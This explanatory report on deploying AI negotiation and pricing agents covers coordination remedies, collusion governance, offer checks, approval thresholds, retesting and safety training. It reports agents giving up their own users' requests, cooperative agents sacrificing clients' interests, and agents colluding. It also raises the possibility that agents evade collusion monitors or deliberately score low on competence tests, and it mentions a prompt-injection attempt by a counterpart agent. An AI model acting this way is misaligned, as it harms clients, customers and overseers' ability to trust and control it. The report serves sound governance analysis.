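The wording mattered more than the change of partner. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 points, probably because it led models to consider their own score. In coordination scenarios, shuffling the order of the options lowered the rate by 10.5 points, since some models had been matching by picking the first option. Two real agents may well receive the same options in different orders. The firm should therefore test with the instructions and data formats its agent will use.

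### Comparing strength

A firm often won't know which model its counterpart uses, but it can test its agent against several likely models, as both buyer and seller. If the results hardly differ between models, the firm can worry less about which one it will face. If they differ a lot, it needs to know how much it could lose against the strongest one.

Project Deal showed that people with weaker agents can lose money without noticing, so the firm shouldn't wait for complaints. Sellers may also lose more than buyers. In the simulated sales described by Stanford HAI, weaker agents cost buyers little on average, but sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. A small supplier that bargains with a large company's agent could be in this position. One of the researchers thinks firms should be more open about their use of AI, which would also make such comparisons easier.

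A firm with the weaker agent may not need to buy a better one. It can ask several suppliers for fixed quotes and take the cheapest, so that competition between them partly replaces bargaining skill. This fails if the suppliers collude. A firm with the stronger agent should check its most one-sided deals, because a supplier may not come back if it later discovers that it got worse terms by having the weaker agent.

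### Rules that change behaviour

Cobben and colleagues tried five remedies on six models: messages before the game, contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator worked best. They report an improvement of up to 31%, measured in percentage points. The rate of socially best choices rose from 62% to about 93%, so the failure rate fell by roughly four-fifths, from 38% to about 7%.

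Each remedy was only text added to the prompt, so no mediator existed. The result shows that models tend to follow advice they believe is trustworthy. That tendency is enough to solve a coordination game, because each player wants to follow the advice if it expects the other player to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the advice doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish agent would still defect. An operator who builds a real mediator would also need to protect it, since anyone who took control of it could steer every agent that trusts it.

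Contracts raised the average by only 3 points, and they made results worse in Chicken. Models that predicted the other side would back down often pressed ahead, and the share of games in which neither side backed down rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. To be useful in such a game, an agreement has to settle which side gives way.

Rules have a harder job when the agents profit from breaking them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market where two sellers repeatedly chose how much of several products to supply. Sellers can collude in such a market by each specialising in different products, which leaves both with less competition. The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each:

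- **No governance:** the agents faced only the market's own incentives.
- **A written ban:** the prompt prohibited collusion.
- **A governance graph:** a public document listed the permitted states of the market, the penalties for leaving them and the ways back to good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market's results, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log.

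Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without governance to 5.6% with the graph. The written ban made no reliable difference. The usual economics of deterrence helps to explain why. If *q* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *g* the gain from colluding, a selfish seller will obey only if

*q* × *F* > *g*

If colluding earns a seller an extra $50 a day and the monitor catches it one day in ten, the fine *F* has to exceed $500 to make collusion unprofitable on average. Under a written ban with no penalty, *F* is zero.

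The result covers sellers on the same model and on different ones, which makes it more convincing. However, the researchers measured collusion from market structure, the same kind of evidence that triggers penalties. An agent that predicted the monitor well might learn to collude in a way that neither the researchers' measure nor the penalty system would detect. A single firm also can't impose such a system on its suppliers, so the marketplace's owner would have to run it.

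### Borrowing from the law on cartels

Governments have long fought collusion among people. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Idowu and colleagues (2026) sort the measures used against it into five groups and map them to AI agents. The groups are sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring and auditing, changes to market design, and governance.

Auditing could be easier with agents than with people, because an operator can record every message. Leniency, which spares the first cartel member to confess, could be harder to apply. It puts the members in a prisoner's dilemma where each is tempted to confess, but many models cooperate in that game when they think the other player will choose as they do, so two copies of a model might both stay silent.

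Idowu and colleagues also identify four open problems:

- **Attribution:** it may be unclear who is responsible if two agents collude without instructions.
- **Changing identities:** an operator can delete a banned agent and start an identical one under a new name, so penalties may have to fall on the operator.
- **The boundary:** a rule against collusion shouldn't also stop useful cooperation.
- **Adaptation:** agents may learn to avoid whatever the monitor looks for.

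The second and third problems also affect the choice of channels. Agents on the same team usually need a way to share plans, and sometimes an incentive to do so, such as the small bonus that nearly tripled o3's output. Competing sellers need much less contact. Removing their private channel makes an explicit agreement harder, but they may still match prices, as Anthropic's pricing experiment showed.

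### Checking offers before they go out

Agents from different companies can already find and message one another through the Agent2Agent standard. It specifies how messages travel but does not ensure that negotiations are fair or efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds a fixed order of offers and replies, and a program that checks each message against the rules before the other side receives it.

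With structured offers, both tested models reached agreement every time, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. With 30 trials per condition, this is a difference of one or two negotiations and could easily be luck. The program also made the outcomes less variable. When a task required three agents to divide things fairly, they succeeded only 4.2% of the time.

Their auction experiment shows the risk of trusting a rule because economists have proved that it works. In the auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A buyer who values a bike at $85 should bid $85, since a higher bid risks winning at a price above $85, and a lower one risks losing the bike when it would have sold for less than $85. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, but the other did so in only one trial. The item still went to the buyer who valued it most every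 time, since the second model's bids were close to its true values, but an operator who assumed that both models bid their true values would have been wrong about one of them.

The simplest check, and probably the most useful, is to stop an agent from breaking its owner's limit. Some sellers' agents in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues sold below their limits, and a one-line comparison would have caught every case. The check should run on the owner's side, because a shared program with access to both sides' limits could leak them.

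### When the agent must ask

Asking a person makes sense when

chance of a mistake the person would catch × loss from the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose a firm pays $3 to have a person check a deal, 2% of deals contain a mistake that the person would catch, and such a mistake costs 30% of the price on average. A check then saves an expected 0.6% of the price, so the firm should check deals above $500. The cost of a check should include the delay, because a counterpart that knows the agent is in a hurry can demand more.

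Some events call for a person whatever the price:

- **Clashing instructions:** two users have asked for incompatible things. In Anthropic's programming conflict, some agents settled the matter among themselves and gave up what their own users had requested.
- **An understanding with a competitor:** the counterpart proposes coordinating prices or dividing customers.
- **A suspected attack:** the counterpart asks for private information or hides instructions in its messages. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes an agent that tried this trick, known as prompt injection, in Vaccaro's experiments.

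An agent can also be too suspicious. If it treats every odd message as an attack, it will lose good deals and may start conflicts. Colliander, citing a Financial Times report, writes that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The firm deploying the agent can test its own approvers by occasionally including a deal that they ought to reject. If they approve it, their checks are giving little protection.

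### Retesting after a model change

Affonso found that cooperation can shift sharply from one model version to the next. General capability benchmarks won't reveal such a shift, so the firm needs to repeat its own tests, with enough trials to distinguish a real change from luck.

Suppose the old version cooperated in 50% of test episodes, and the firm wants to detect a fall to 40%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard approximation for the number of episodes per version is

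*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.4, the formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

The firm needs about 385 episodes with each version, or 770 in all. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 1,560 per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. With 30 episodes per version, the firm could reliably detect only a fall of about 32 points or more, such as from 50% to 18%.

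The episodes have to be independent, and the rounds of one game are not. An agent that defects in round 3 will often defect in round 4 because of what happened in round 3. If *m* is the number of rounds in a game and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the total number of rounds has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For ten-round games with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the firm would need about 2,120 rounds per version, or 212 games. A tester who counted 39 games as 390 independent decisions would be far too confident.

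The two tests must also differ only in the model. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that measured cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. If a firm switched its test from English to Spanish when it changed models, it couldn't tell which change had caused a fall in cooperation.

Shorter tests can help the firm choose which situations to test fully. Za and colleagues used five to ten scenarios to calibrate a forecast of how a model would behave in others. The forecast explained 51% of the variation on average and 70% in the best case, which is not enough to replace full tests. They also found that models reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational", so the firm should retest its prompts along with the model.

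### Training agents for safer play

Developers can try to train better conduct into the agent itself, so that it depends less on outside rules. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, subtract three penalties from the agent's ordinary reward:

*J* = *u* − λₑ*e* − λ꜀*c* − λₓ*x*

Here *u* is what the agent earns, *e* is how much hostile opponents gain by exploiting it, *c* is how readily it goes along with a colluding partner, and *x* is the wider harm, such as failed negotiations. Each λ sets how much its penalty counts.

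Two small models were trained first by imitating expert play and then by reinforcement learning with the penalties. The table shows how much hostile opponents gained at each stage, so lower numbers are better.

| | Original | After imitation | After penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4, negotiation** | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| **Qwen 3.5, negotiation** | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| **Qwen 3.5, poker (best version)** | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
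| **Qwen 3.5, poker (final version)** | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Imitating mostly cooperative players made both models easier to exploit in negotiation, but the second stage reversed this. Gemma's negotiation earnings also rose from 6.04 to 10.93.

The method has several drawbacks. In the auction, both models earned more than before but had a smaller lead over their opponents, so a developer that wanted its agent to win would have a reason not to use it. Neither model reached a positive overall safety score in the auction. In poker, the version of Qwen that nobody could exploit lost 0.27 chips a hand, whereas the original had roughly broken even. Further training then made Qwen more exploitable than it had been before training, so a developer would need to test throughout training and might have to discard the final version.

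It is also hard to tell how much the penalties contributed. Training uses GRPO, so a penalty that is the same for every attempt in a group cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this and say they compute the first penalty separately for each attempt, but their published algorithm subtracts a shared one. Their main results also lack a comparison with reinforcement learning on earnings alone, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

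Even if the penalties work as intended, *e* only protects the agent from its opponents. In a negotiation, the agent could still take almost the whole surplus from a weak counterpart without increasing *e*. To protect the counterpart, a developer would need to add another penalty, such as one based on how much the agent takes beyond its Nash share.

### Loyalty and fairness

How much protection the other side deserves is partly an ethical question. People who represent others already face it, which is why Anthropic has been consulting law firms. According to Colliander, the company has explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and rules. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Financial Times report, adds that Anthropic is studying negotiating norms for models that deal with one another. Anthropic declined to comment.

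The folding bike sale shows what such a document would have to settle. Most people would let the seller's agent keep its $45 limit secret, and few would let it lie about the latch. The harder case is a buyer who offers $85 because it has mistaken the bike for a newer model. An agent that owed everything to its client would accept the offer, while one with some duty to the other side would correct the mistake and lose its client money. If the instructions don't cover this case, what the agent does will depend on the model's disposition and may change with the next update.

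Clients may lose little when their agents are fair. In Anthropic's book swap, 201 employees traded through agents. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference. Vaccaro's negotiations also support this, since warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

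A small average loss can still be unfair to particular clients. 凤凰网 reports that some cooperative agents accepted books their clients had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. That is generous if the clients agreed to it, but otherwise the agents were giving away something that belonged to their clients. The mandate should therefore state how much of the client's gain the agent may sacrifice, and for whom.

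Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass an exam before they can practise and must seek the best available price. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. This test matters because an agent can't faithfully carry out wishes it has misread, and misreadings were common in the book swap. The certificate would also have to lapse when the model changes.

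### Limiting the skill or spreading it

If strong agents take advantage of weak ones, society could try to limit how strategically competent agents become, or try to give everyone a competent one. According to Vaccaro, capable models could bring skilled negotiation to people who could never afford a representative, but the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

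One argument for limiting agents' strategic competence is that much of what a better bargainer gains is someone else's loss. If both sides upgrade their agents, the price may hardly change, yet both have paid for the upgrade and neither can safely be the first to stop upgrading. More skilled agents may also be better at deceiving others and hiding collusion from a monitor.

Limiting agents' strategic competence would have drawbacks, though. More capable agents also waste less of the surplus and reach more truces, and it isn't clear how a developer could remove the skill without losing these benefits. If only some developers observed the limit, their customers would be vulnerable to exploitation by everyone else's agents. Enforcement would also need an accepted measure of strategic competence, and a model might deliberately score low on it.

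The choice depends partly on whether the harm comes from the gap in skill between agents or from their overall level of skill. In a sale between two parties, the gap causes most of the harm, so making skilled agents more widely available should help. Among sellers who set prices, it may not help at all. In the pricing tests by Keppo and colleagues, a gap in model size made almost no difference to how high two patient sellers kept their prices. Giving every seller an equally good agent would leave customers paying the higher price. The better remedy there is to limit what agents can see, what they can say and what they can gain by colluding, whatever their skill.

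Marketplaces could make some of these choices without waiting for agreement on a general limit. They could offer every user the same default agent, as Anthropic did in two of Project Deal's four runs, or require agents to disclose which model they use. Neither measure would do much for people who prefer to bargain for themselves, because they could still face an agent that predicts them better than they can predict it. Fixed prices and a right to cancel may help these people more than access to a better agent would.
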